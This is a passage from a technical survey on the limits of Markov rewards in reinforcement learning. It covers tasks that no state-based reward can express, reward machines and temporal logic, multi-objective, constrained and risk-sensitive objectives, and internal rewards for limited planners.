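| Policy ordering | which policies are better than, worse than or as good as which others | the policies' values come in that order |
| Trajectory ordering | the same comparisons between courses of events of N steps | their discounted returns over N steps come in that order |

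The environment is a finite MDP without a reward function, with a fixed discount factor and a start state from which values are measured. All policies are deterministic. Both kinds of ordering can leave some pairs unranked. A trajectory ordering can represent an instruction such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, getting halfway within twenty.

### Two jobs and two shifts

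Suppose a bakery has one worker, who can either bake (action 1) or clean (action 2) in each of two daily shifts, morning and afternoon. The manager wants both jobs done every day and doesn't mind which comes first. The state is the current shift, and the shifts alternate whatever the worker does.

Let π12 be the policy of baking in the morning and cleaning in the afternoon, and name the other three policies in the same way. Only π12 and π21 are acceptable. Since the worker's choices don't affect which shift comes next, each shift's action adds its own amount to the value. Say that baking adds m₁ and cleaning m₂ in the morning, and that they add n₁ and n₂ in the afternoon, counting all future days with discounting. Then

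V(π12) + V(π21) = (m₁ + n₂) + (m₂ + n₁)

V(π11) + V(π22) = (m₁ + n₁) + (m₂ + n₂)

The two sums are equal. If both acceptable policies were better than both of the others, the first sum would be larger, so no reward can express the task. The manager's preferences also violate the fifth axiom, because the better job for the afternoon depends on what the worker did in the morning.

Abel and colleagues note that the same reasoning rules out the matching trajectory ordering, and that no choice of transition probabilities or discount factor would let a reward on the current state express the task.

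They also consider a looser standard, in which every acceptable policy must beat every unacceptable one but the acceptable ones needn't tie. The manager's task still can't be expressed, because the argument from the two sums never assumed a tie. But some other tasks can be expressed only under the looser standard. Suppose the worker only has to bake at least once a day, so that π22 is the only unacceptable policy. If the other three tie, the equation forces π22 to tie with them. A reward of 1 for baking and 0 for cleaning meets the looser standard because it ranks π22 last.

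### Always moving in the same direction

Another task from Abel and colleagues is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction. The state is the robot's square, and the four acceptable policies are left everywhere, right everywhere, up everywhere and down everywhere.

Suppose some reward made these four policies better than all others, and "always left" had the highest value. If "always up" isn't optimal, policy iteration can change its action in one square without lowering its value. The resulting policy goes up in every square but one, so it is unacceptable, yet it is at least as good as "always up", which contradicts the assumption. If "always up" is optimal, then going left from the start square and up everywhere else is optimal too. That policy is also unacceptable, so this case contradicts the assumption as well.

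By the same argument, a reward on the current state can express a set of acceptable policies only if any policy in the set can be turned into any other by changing one state's action at a time, without leaving the set. The bakery example fails this condition because π12 and π21 differ in both shifts, and the manager rejects the only two policies between them.

A third impossible task is less troubling. Suppose the process never reaches state 2, whatever the decision maker does, but the designer accepts only policies that take action 1 there. Two policies that differ only in state 2 have the same value from the start state, so no reward can distinguish them. They also behave identically, so the designer loses nothing by accepting both. Pitis's axioms rule out such preferences.

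Abel and Ho later restated the theorem as if every environment had an impossible task, but the original proof shows only that some do. With a single state, for example, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest expresses any set of acceptable policies.

### Finding a reward or ruling one out

A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking that action in that state times the expected discounted number of times the policy does so. These expected counts don't depend on the rewards, so the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards, and a linear program can search for suitable ones.

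Given a set of acceptable policies, the program of Abel and colleagues searches for a reward that gives them all equal values and makes every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state worse by at least ε. It makes ε as large as possible, with a fixed limit on the rewards because doubling them all would otherwise double ε. If the largest ε is above 0, the program has found a reward that expresses the task; if it is 0, no such reward exists, as in the bakery.

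It is enough to compare the acceptable policies with these neighbours, because any other unacceptable policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal, and on the way it must become a neighbour at least as good as the policy it started from. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but each has only eight neighbours. For an ordering, the program has one constraint for each comparison.

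The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the task, but the task may be very long. With 20 states and two actions, a complete policy ordering ranks more than a million policies.

The program also requires that rewards can be any numbers. A designer might prefer to give 1 for good states and 0 for all others, but Abel and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable reward exists for a given list of policy comparisons is then NP-hard. In their proof, each variable of a logical formula has two final states, one for "true" and one for "false". An action that leads to either with equal probability must be worth more than 0 and less than 1, so exactly one of the two states has a reward of 1. Further comparisons require each clause to be true, so any suitable rewards give values for the variables that satisfy the formula.

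### One task in several environments

A designer may want a single reward that works in several environments, such as different buildings. If the environments are known and have the same states and actions, the linear program can combine their constraints. But a common reward may not exist even when each environment has a suitable one.

Suppose a robot starts in room 1 or room 2 with equal probability, and should press button A in room 1 and button B in room 2. In the first building, A keeps the robot where it is and B moves it to the other room, so pressing the right buttons takes the robot to room 1 and keeps it there. A reward of 1 in room 1 and −1 in room 2 expresses this task. In the second building the buttons are swapped, so the right presses lead to room 2 and the task needs the opposite rewards. Therefore, no reward that depends only on the room works in both buildings.

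Abel and colleagues conclude that a designer must know exactly which environment the agent will be in. Their example supports this only for rewards that depend on the state alone. A reward that also depends on the action, such as 1 for each correct press, would work in both buildings. They suspect that similar problems exist for rewards on states and actions, but they don't prove it.

### How often random tasks fail

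Abel and colleagues tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments to find out whether impossible tasks are rare. For each data point, they drew 200 sets and checked whether each had a suitable reward. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies.

In nearly every setting, some of the sets of policies had no suitable reward. More sets had one under the looser standard than under the strict one. The share that had one fell as the sets grew, and it fell most strikingly as the policies within a set became less alike. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may depend on the environments they chose. Random sets of policies are also unlike most tasks people care about, so the experiment doesn't show how often a designer will run into the problem. But the problem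 also arises with more natural tasks. According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), Markov rewards can express almost no multi-objective or risk-averse tasks.

In a second experiment, they used the program to design a reward for a four-by-three grid with a goal and a fire, where the robot slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the robot moved at right angles to the direction it needed to go until a slip carried it forward. A standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies with the designed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, other policies were optimal, so the algorithm settled on slightly different behaviour.

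### Putting the history into the state

The standard reply to such examples is to add the missing history to the state, as with the two coffees. If the bakery's state includes the job done in the morning, the manager can give a reward of 1 for doing the other job in the afternoon. For the grid task, the state only needs to include the direction of the robot's last move. The first move has a reward of 0, and each later move has a reward of 0 if it repeats that direction and −1 if it doesn't. The best policies are then those that pick a direction and keep to it.

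Abel and colleagues accept that rewards based on history deserve study, but they ask what a reward can express when the states are already fixed. A designer who can change the states can get around their theorem, but the planning problem becomes larger.

Storing one of four directions takes two bits of memory, so a grid of 100 squares becomes an MDP with about 400 states. In general, k bits of memory multiply the number of states by 2ᵏ. A robot that has to visit all 20 rooms of a building needs 20 bits to record which ones it has seen, which turns 20 states into as many as 21 million. This is the same growth that makes planning with many state variables intractable.

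Some of this difficulty comes from the task itself. Getting to one room quickly is easy, but finding the quickest route through all 20 is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard however we write the reward.

Recording the full history creates far more possibilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) estimates that there can be (|S| + |A|)ᴴ histories with H entries, each a state or an action, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For 100 squares and four moves, ten entries give about 10²⁰ histories. Designers therefore need a way to record only what the reward depends on.

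### Reward machines

A reward machine is a small automaton that follows the events relevant to a task and determines the rewards. Suppose a robot has to collect the post and then take it to the office. Its machine needs three states:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no post | robot reaches the mailbox | has post | 0 |
| has post | robot reaches the office | done | 1 |

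Any other event leaves the machine in the same state and gives a reward of 0. A labelling function maps each step in the environment to one of these events, so most of what the robot does need not affect the machine.

The planner then treats each pair of an environment state and a machine state as one state. The reward is Markov on these pairs, so every method for ordinary MDPs applies. Before the delivery there are only twice as many states as in the original problem, however long the robot takes. But the agent has to know the machine's state, because otherwise reaching the office would sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0 with no difference the agent could observe.

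Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020) point out in *Reward Machines* that such machines can describe sequences, loops and conditions. A learning algorithm usually receives only the rewards, but they also give it the machine itself. The algorithm can then split the task into parts, or use one step of experience to work out what would have happened in other machine states. In their experiments, this reduced the experience needed.

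### Goals in temporal logic

A designer may find it easier to state the goal as a formula than to write the machine by hand. Linear temporal logic adds words such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The post task becomes "eventually reach the mailbox, and after that eventually reach the office", and we could add "never enter the kitchen". A formula is true or false of a whole sequence of events, and the usual objective is to maximise the probability that it is true.

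Translating such formulas into ordinary MDPs is an old idea, and *Rewarding Behaviors* gave an algorithm that does it automatically. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) uses a related logic for finite sequences of events and turns each formula into an automaton. The new state combines the original state with the current state of every automaton, and the agent earns a formula's reward when its automaton reaches a final state. Ten formulas whose automata have three states each can therefore multiply the number of states by 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

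Some temporal logic formulas describe infinite sequences of events, such as "always eventually return to the charger". No finite record can show whether a robot will keep returning forever. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) therefore ranks temporal logic above reward machines, which it says can't express conditions on infinite sequences.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, reached a different conclusion because they compared the policy orderings that each method can produce. By that measure, reward machines and temporal logic can each express tasks that the other can't. A temporal logic formula ranks policies only by their probability of success, whereas a reward machine can add up rewards of different sizes. The researchers compared 17 ways of specifying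 objectives and argue that none is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

### Machines with more memory

An ordinary reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't track something that may grow without limit. Suppose a robot has to find a treasure in a maze and return by exactly the same route. If routes can be any length, two different routes must leave the machine in the same state, and it then can't check whether the robot is returning by the one it took.

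*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a list that the machine can read and change only at the top. The machine puts each move on the stack on the way in. On the way back, it takes the moves off one by one and checks that the robot makes the opposite move. After up to 20 moves in four directions, the stack can have about 1.5 trillion different contents, so a policy that depends on the whole stack would be enormous. But the robot needs only the top entry to know where to go next, which leaves five cases, one for each direction and one for an empty stack.

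*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) lets the machine store values in variables. A task can then require a robot to move south as far as it earlier moved north. Since that distance can be any number, the machine may have infinitely many states. An earlier system that used the same language didn't show the agent the machine's state. When Donnelly and colleagues made it visible, agents learned history-dependent tasks more effectively.

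*FORM* (2025) also extends reward machines, using first-order logic for their conditions so that a single condition can refer to every object of some kind instead of naming each one.

### When the machine sees only observations

In a POMDP, the reward may depend on a hidden state, but a reward machine receives only the observations. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) proved in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* that, for some very small problems of this kind, no finite reward machine can reproduce the expected returns.

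Their example is a guessing game with a hidden coin. The player can peek at the coin as often as they like, but each peek shows the correct side with a fixed probability, say 0.8. A guess ends the game and earns 1 if it is correct. This reward is Markov in the hidden state, so a designer who can see the coin can specify it without difficulty. A machine that receives only the results of the peeks has to give the expected reward of a guess instead. If every peek has shown heads, a guess of heads is right with probability 0.8 after one peek, about 0.94 after two, and about 0.98 after three.

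If the machine were in the same state after two peeks as after three, it would give the same reward for a guess in both cases, and a policy that guesses at one of those points would have the wrong expected return. Each peek that shows heads therefore needs a new machine state, and no finite number of states is enough if the player can peek forever. With at most H steps, the machine needs at least H − 1 states.

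Malegaonkar and colleagues also show that a finite machine does exist if the observations can lead to only finitely many beliefs about the hidden state, because the machine can use those beliefs as its own states. For example, if every peek revealed the coin for certain, the player could only ever be sure of heads or sure of tails.

The impossibility proof requires the expected returns to match exactly, but discounting makes them easy to approximate in this game. At γ = 0.9, a machine with fewer than 200 states that counts heads minus tails, up to 88 in either direction, gives every policy's expected return to within 0.0001.

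## Several objectives, risk and constraints

The bakery's manager had two objectives to combine, and most designers have more. A workshop's owner may want profit, safety and on-time orders, and may also dislike large swings in income. An ordinary MDP needs a scalar reward, so the owner has to combine these into a single number, and researchers disagree about how much is lost in doing so.

### Is a single reward enough?

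In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving to maximise a reward. Bowling and colleagues distinguish this from Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which is about goals. Someone could accept that every goal can be written as a reward and still doubt that maximising a reward would produce intelligence.

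The 2021 paper describes a hypothetical agent that earns a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help and even build a corporation. Maximizing a simple reward could therefore require many abilities if the world is complicated enough. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the claim is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that the paper repeats it instead of offering specific evidence.

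Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that a scalar reward could produce learning, imitation and basic language. They object to the assumption that reward should be scalar, and propose giving the agent a vector of separate rewards. Silver and his coauthors had written that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse utilities. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums miss some trade-offs and can't express strict priorities.

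Each side also calls the other's problem a special case. Silver and his coauthors describe methods for several objectives as specialised solutions that don't usually generalise. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is a reward vector of length one. That's true, but a longer vector doesn't define a task until somebody decides how to trade off its components.

A better argument for vector rewards is that the owner's priorities change. An agent that sees each reward separately can learn about goals it isn't currently pursuing, so it can switch to them quickly. Preparing for every possible priority can take a lot of computation, though. Suppose twenty jobs take 1, 2, 4, 8 hours and so on, and each goes to one of two customers. There are about a million ways to divide them, each with a different trade-off, and no division is better for both customers than another.

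Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that although evolution selects for reproduction, animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain. They claim that no single signal could combine pain and hunger, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can be left for hours or days. This seems weaker than their other arguments, because a scalar reward can depend on the state, which includes how hungry the animal is. Eating could earn a reward of 10 when the animal is hungry and 1 when it is full. They concede that a single objective can produce creatures with several drives, as evolution did, but think designers would do better to build the drives in directly.

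Vamplew and colleagues' last argument is about safety. They compare the pebble collector to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up all available resources to make paperclips. With separate objectives, people could at least inspect and adjust the trade-offs. If a parrot got loose in an automated factory, a system that scored animal safety, human safety and production separately might detect that it had never had to weigh them against each other, and ask a person or shut down. But a list of objectives can still leave out something important, and they admit that their approach wouldn't guarantee control of a superhuman system.

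In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) repeat that a single reward may be enough for broad intelligence, but concede that such a reward doesn't seem to suit an AI that users can steer towards their own goals. They suggest that the agent could still maximise a single number, which a neural network would compute from measurements to fit what the user wants. For the goal "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's feedback would correct the combination over time.

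Silver and Sutton now have companies that build agents on related ideas. Silver's is reportedly worth $5 billion and is pursuing superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab, whose agents are meant to learn continually from their own experience (Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*).

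The critics' view has gained support in work on learning from human feedback, where a program usually learns a single reward from people's comparisons. *LEMUR* (2026) argues that a single reward can mix up distinct criteria, and learns a separate reward for each kind of feedback. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that using a single reward is part of the reason language models sometimes become less helpful as they become safer. But standard methods often still use a single reward, as *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a vector-based proposal as research rather than mainstream practice.

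### When several rewards reduce to one

Suppose there are k reward functions R₁, …, R_k, and let Jᵢ(π) be the expected return of policy π under Rᵢ. An objective ranks policies by these k numbers. To scalarise it is to find one Markov reward that ranks all policies in the same order, including randomised ones, in the same environment and with the same discount factor. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate prove that if any reward does this, then so does a weighted sum:

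R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + w_kR_k(s, a)

An objective that doesn't amount to a linear weighting therefore has no scalar reward.

The proof relies on the earlier point that a policy's expected return is linear in its visit counts, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. If two policies have the same k returns, the objective ranks them equally, so the single reward must give them equal returns too. The return under the single reward is therefore a linear function of the visit counts that can't change while J₁, …, J_k stay the same, so it must be a weighted sum of them, perhaps plus a constant. The rest of the proof checks that policies produce a wide enough range of visit counts for this step to hold.

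For example, a workshop has two customers and three deterministic policies. Switching between the customers wastes time, so serving both gets fewer orders done:

| Policy | Orders for first customer | Orders for second customer | Worse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| serve only the first | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| serve only the second | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| serve both | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An owner who maximises the worse of the two scores picks the third policy. With weights w and 1 − w, the policies' weighted scores are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. The first two add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more and the third policy never ranks first. Weights of −1 each would put it first, with −8 against −10 for the other two, but serving nobody would then score even higher.

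If these three policies were the only ones, a reward that isn't a weighted sum could make serving both optimal by giving 1 for that choice and 0 for the others. But the owner can also toss a coin between the first two policies. Each expected return is then 5, so the coin toss beats serving both on the worse of the two returns. Any scalar reward gives the coin toss the average value of the two policies, so it can't rank the toss above serving both while ranking each policy below. Preferring a coin toss between two equally good policies to either one violates the independence axiom.

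Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that each person in a group has a utility function, that the group has one too, and that whenever two lotteries give every person the same expected utility, they also give the group the same expected utility. He showed that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. In an MDP, the k rewards correspond to the individual utilities, and the scalar reward corresponds to the group's utility.

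Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover MDPs directly, because it assumes finitely many outcomes and considers every lottery over them. An MDP can have infinitely many courses of events, and its policies can produce only some of the possible lotteries over them.

### Priorities, thresholds and limits

The theorem also rules out most strict priorities. A large enough penalty can put safety first when there are finitely many policies to compare, but not when policies can be randomised, because they can then differ in safety by as little as we like. Suppose safety and profit both run from 0 to 1, and safety has a million times the weight of profit. A policy with full profit and a safety score of 0.9999999 then beats a perfectly safe policy with no profit, although the owner, who puts safety first, would prefer the perfectly safe one.

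Planning for lexicographic objectives still takes fairly little computation when we can list the states. The planner solves the MDP for the first reward, keeps only the actions that are optimal for it, and solves the smaller problem for the second reward. With k rewards, this means solving k ordinary MDPs. But an approximate planner rarely finds exact ties between actions, so unless it treats nearly equal actions as tied, the lower-priority rewards may never affect its choices.

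An owner may instead set thresholds and prefer policies that meet more of them. Skalse and Abate show that a scalar reward can express this preference only if every policy meets the same thresholds. A planner can test every combination of thresholds, but ten thresholds give 1,024 combinations.

In a constrained MDP, the owner maximises one return while keeping others within limits. The usual method is a linear program whose unknowns are the visit counts x(s, a):

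maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) for every state s′

and Σ d(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ D, with every x(s, a) at least 0

Here μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, d(s, a) is the quantity the owner wants to limit, and D is the limit. The equations ensure that the process enters each state as often as we take an action there. Dividing x(s, a) by its sum over all actions in s gives the policy's probability of taking action a in s. Each further limit adds one line to the program, so planning still takes time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

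Suppose the workshop's machine starts in good condition and γ = 0.9. Repairing it whenever it is worn earns 77.1, and the expected discounted number of repairs is 1.53. If the mechanic's availability limits that number to 1, the best policy repairs a worn machine with probability 0.31 and earns 71.7. The only deterministic policy within the limit never repairs the machine and earns 61.4.

Adding a penalty for each repair can't replace the limit. With an extra penalty of 10, always repairing is still best, but at 11 it's best never to repair. At about 10.29 every policy ties, so the penalty doesn't favor repairing 31% of the time over any other policy. With one limit, an optimal policy needs to choose at random in at most one state.

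Some owners would refuse to let chance decide about repairs, but requiring a deterministic policy can make planning much harder. Suppose twenty jobs of various lengths must each go to one of two customers, and each customer must get half the total hours. A randomised policy can toss a coin for each job, but this meets the requirement only on average, so one customer may still get most of the hours on a particular day. A deterministic policy has to find an even split, which is an NP-complete problem.

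Limits can also express tasks that no Markov reward can. The bakery's manager could score baking and cleaning separately and require each score to equal what one job a day would earn. Of the four deterministic policies, only the two acceptable ones meet both requirements. Skalse and Abate cite Miura (2022) for a general proof that constrained MDPs can express more sets of acceptable policies than Markov rewards can.

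The same kind of program can maximise the smallest of several returns. This means adding one unknown, z, and maximising it while requiring every return to be at least z. For the two customers, the solution is the coin toss.

### Risk and the reward so far

An owner may care about how much a return varies as well as its average. Skalse and Abate give the example of a choice between a certain return of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5. Suppose the owner's utility is the square root of the return, so each extra unit is worth less than the last. The certain 5 then has a utility of about 2.24, while the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.66, the same as a certain return of 2.75.

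If this were the owner's only decision, rewards of √5 and √11 would work. But a return is the sum of the rewards. Two payments of 5 should have a utility of √10, or about 3.16, while two rewards of √5 add up to about 4.47.

The owner's choice also depends on past earnings. An owner who has earned 100 compares √105, about 10.25, with the average of √111 and √100, about 10.27, and should take the gamble. The gamble is the better choice whenever past earnings are above 10.125. With a Markov reward, some optimal policy always ignores the past, so no Markov reward can make it necessary to refuse the gamble when poor and take it when rich in the same state.

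Skalse and Abate prove a general version for fixed discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank every conceivable course of events in the same order, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Therefore, no Markov reward can have a return equal to the square root of the original return. The proof covers courses of events that a particular environment may not allow, and a suitable reward can exist in a tree-shaped environment, where each state can be reached in only one way. However, the designer needs to know the whole tree to write that reward.

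Exponential utility is one important exception if the discount can vary. For example, a utility of 1 − e^(−0.1G) for an undiscounted total G also favours the sure 5. An earlier payment of r multiplies all later differences in utility by e^(−0.1r), so past earnings never change the best choice. Each payment of r can then be given a Markov reward of 1 − e^(−0.1r) and a discount of e^(−0.1r), as the Markov reward theorem allows.

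For other utilities, we can add the reward so far to the state. If the owner has earned y and receives r, the new reward is the change in utility, √(y + r) − √y, and an ordinary planner can maximise the sum. However, if each of 100 steps gives a whole-number reward from 0 to 10, there are 1,001 possible totals, so there can be up to 1,001 times as many states. Tracking totals for two such objectives can multiply the number of states by about a million. With discounting, nearly every history has its own total, so the planner usually has to round the totals.

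*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires et al., 2025) combines a running total of rewards, called the stock, with an estimate of the whole distribution of future returns. The planner can then maximise, for example, the average return in the worst 5% of cases. It has to store a distribution for each state and stock, whereas ordinary value iteration stores one number per state.

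With several objectives, the owner has to decide whether to apply the utility to average returns or to each episode's returns separately. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, give an example in which the first step gives a reward of 4 on one of two objectives, chosen by chance. The agent then decides which objective gets another 4. An agent that remembers the first reward can always finish with 4 on each objective. An agent that sees only the current state picks the same objective again half the time, so the lower of its two returns in each episode averages 2, even though choosing by coin toss gives average returns of 4 and 4.

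Vamplew and Foale point out a drawback that earlier work had overlooked. Unlike an ordinary agent, this one still needs rewards after it has learned its policy, because it has to keep its running total. That can be a problem for a robot whose training rewards came from motion-capture sensors that its owner won't have. The robot could use a learned model to predict the rewards, but in the example the model would predict an average of 2 and 2 for the first step, so the agent would be guessing again. A sure 3 and 3, if available, would then be the better choice. They therefore recommend training with the predicted rewards from the start if the real ones won't be available later.

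The running total settles part of the dispute over scalar rewards. Silver and his coauthors are right that a scalar reward can represent a risk-averse utility if the state includes enough of the past. It can also represent several objectives if the owner judges each episode separately. But it cannot represent the goal of maximising the worse of two averages, because even when the reward depends on the whole history, the value of a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of their values. *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, an earlier version of Skalse and Abate's work, claimed to disprove Sutton's hypothesis with examples of risk aversion and of multiple objectives. The risk example disproves it only if the state cannot be expanded to include more of the past, and maximising the worse average violates one of the axioms that Bowling and colleagues require.

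### What the agent could have done

Rewards usually depend on what happens, but some instructions are about what could happen. A robot told to "always be able to return to the start" can obey without ever going back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, and give them rewards that depend on the environment's transition probabilities as well as on the state and action.

An ordinary reward can express a modal task in any one known environment. If a storeroom door locks behind the robot, for example, the designer can work out that the robot can't get back and penalize entering. In another building, the same door might open from both sides, and the penalty would be a mistake. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward expresses a modal task in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on the transitions.

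If we can list the states, a computer can find the ones that lead back to the start by searching backwards from it. This takes time roughly proportional to the number of possible transitions. With many state variables, though, there are too many states to search.

Skalse and Abate sketch, but haven't tested, a learning method for unknown environments. Alongside its main task, the agent learns the value of a side task that gives a reward of 1 for reaching the start. This value is 0 wherever return is impossible, so the agent can use it to cancel the main reward there. To keep the agent away from states near danger, the side task could instead give a reward of 1 for reaching an unsafe state, with a discount factor of 0.7. The agent subtracts the value of this task from its main reward, which lowers the reward by 0.49 when danger is two steps away and by about 0.03 when it is ten steps away.

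Each side task needs its own value function, and the agent may have to explore places that don't matter for its main task. The method also relies on the optimal values of the side tasks, which can be as hard to find as any other optimal values. For example, an agent that hasn't discovered the way out of a safe room will treat the room as a trap.

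## Choosing a reward for a planner that falls short of the optimum

A designer who only needs one particular policy to rank above all others can always find a reward that does this, provided the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. An appendix to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives a reward of 0 for the action the policy takes in each state and −1 for any other action. The policy then has a value of 0, and any policy that ever behaves differently has a negative value. This method doesn't work for randomised policies. For example, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because whenever that policy is optimal, always playing rock is optimal too.

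As with Pitis's reward for the best policy, the designer must already know the right actions, and the reward may rank the policies below the best one in the wrong order. Suppose one policy for a delivery robot takes a single wrong turn, at the top of a staircase, and the robot falls and lies there until someone collects it. Another policy takes three wrong turns but still delivers the parcel. The first policy loses 1 and the second loses about 3, so the reward ranks the first higher. This does no harm if the planner finds the best route, but a planner that can't find it may choose the policy that makes the robot fall.

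Skalse and Abate define a task as an ordering of all policies, not as a single best policy. They point out that finding the best policy is usually infeasible in robotics, so the reward has to compare the imperfect policies an algorithm might return.

A planner that falls short of the optimum may choose a worse policy even when the reward function orders the policies correctly. In the workshop with γ = 0.9, repairing has a higher discounted return than never repairing, but a planner that looks only one step ahead compares a reward of 4 for running a worn machine with −5 for repairing it, so it never repairs.

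### Stating the goal and guiding the planner

The workshop's owner could give the one-step planner a reward of 5 for a repair instead of −5. The planner would then repair every time, which is the optimal policy. The new reward misstates what a repair costs, but the owner can still use the original rewards to judge the results.

A reward can thus both define the goal and guide the planner. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) call the designer's reward the objective reward and the planner's reward the internal reward. They note that researchers seldom ask whether the two should be the same.

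The optimal reward problem asks which internal reward is best for a given planner. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define it as the reward R that maximises

E[designer's score for what the planner does when it uses R]

where the average covers chance and the environments the planner might face. They had in mind evolution as the designer and an animal's drives as the internal rewards.

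If the candidates for the internal reward include the designer's objective reward, the best candidate scores at least as well as the objective reward by the designer's measure. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a different reward doesn't help an unlimited planner, since it can already do as well as possible with the designer's.

### Experiments with limited planners

Sorg and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated bird that hunts worms on a three-by-three grid. Walls divide the grid into three corridors with dead ends. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer's reward is 1 per worm eaten.

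In the first experiment the bird saw the whole grid but planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. A worm could be eight steps away, so a bird that planned three steps ahead often found none within reach. All its actions then looked equally good, and it moved at random. The internal reward added a bonus for actions that the bird hadn't recently taken in its current square, which made it search systematically. Sorg and colleagues tuned the size of the bonus separately for each planning depth.

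The bonus made no difference at depth 0, where the bird didn't plan at all, or at depth 8 and above, where it could already plan a path to any worm. It helped a great deal at the depths in between, in some cases at least as much as two more steps of lookahead.

In the next three experiments, the bird had unlimited lookahead but a faulty model of its world. In one, the bird couldn't see a worm until reaching it, and planned as if its observations were the full state. In another, the middle of the grid was a dark room with two squares the bird couldn't tell apart. In the last, a fan blew the bird away from the worm, but its model assumed that its movements didn't depend on where the worm was.

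| Worms per 1,000 steps | Random moves | Designer's reward | Best internal reward | Reference planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Fan | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

The reference planner for the hidden-worm problem keeps track of where the worm might be. For the other two problems, the reference planner is the best planner that takes the long way round.

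With the designer's reward, the bird in the hidden-worm problem averaged fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, far worse than moving at random. This was probably because its model predicted that untried actions would change nothing. Once it had found a worm in one corridor, it had no reason to look in the others, although the next worm was always in one of them. In the dark room, the bird kept going in and out on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best internal reward there penalised places where the model's predictions had been wrong, so the bird walked around the room.

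Singh and colleagues studied learners limited by a short life. In their first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by 1 whenever it eats. Drinking adds no fitness, but the agent can't eat while thirsty. Given enough time, its algorithm would learn that drinking leads to eating. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions to see which gave the highest fitness within one lifetime.

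The best reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so drinking improved a hungry agent's reward even before it ate. Every reward that beat the best one that ignored thirst penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. If the penalty was too large, the agent drank so much that it didn't eat often enough.

In a second experiment, boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps and contained food after that. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box slightly rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward function learned to open boxes while they were still empty, so they started eating as soon as the food appeared.

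Simulating one lifetime for each of the 3,240 rewards takes 243 million steps, and a designer with that much computation available might do better to use it for planning. The search makes more sense if the designer can do it in advance and reuse the result. Sorg and colleagues found some evidence that a reward can be reused. An agent using a single reward with rounded coefficients caught 89.6 worms per 1,000 steps in the dark room and 80.1 with the fan, though they call this a small and preliminary test. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) describes another option, which is to improve the reward while the agent is running.

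### Shaping with a potential

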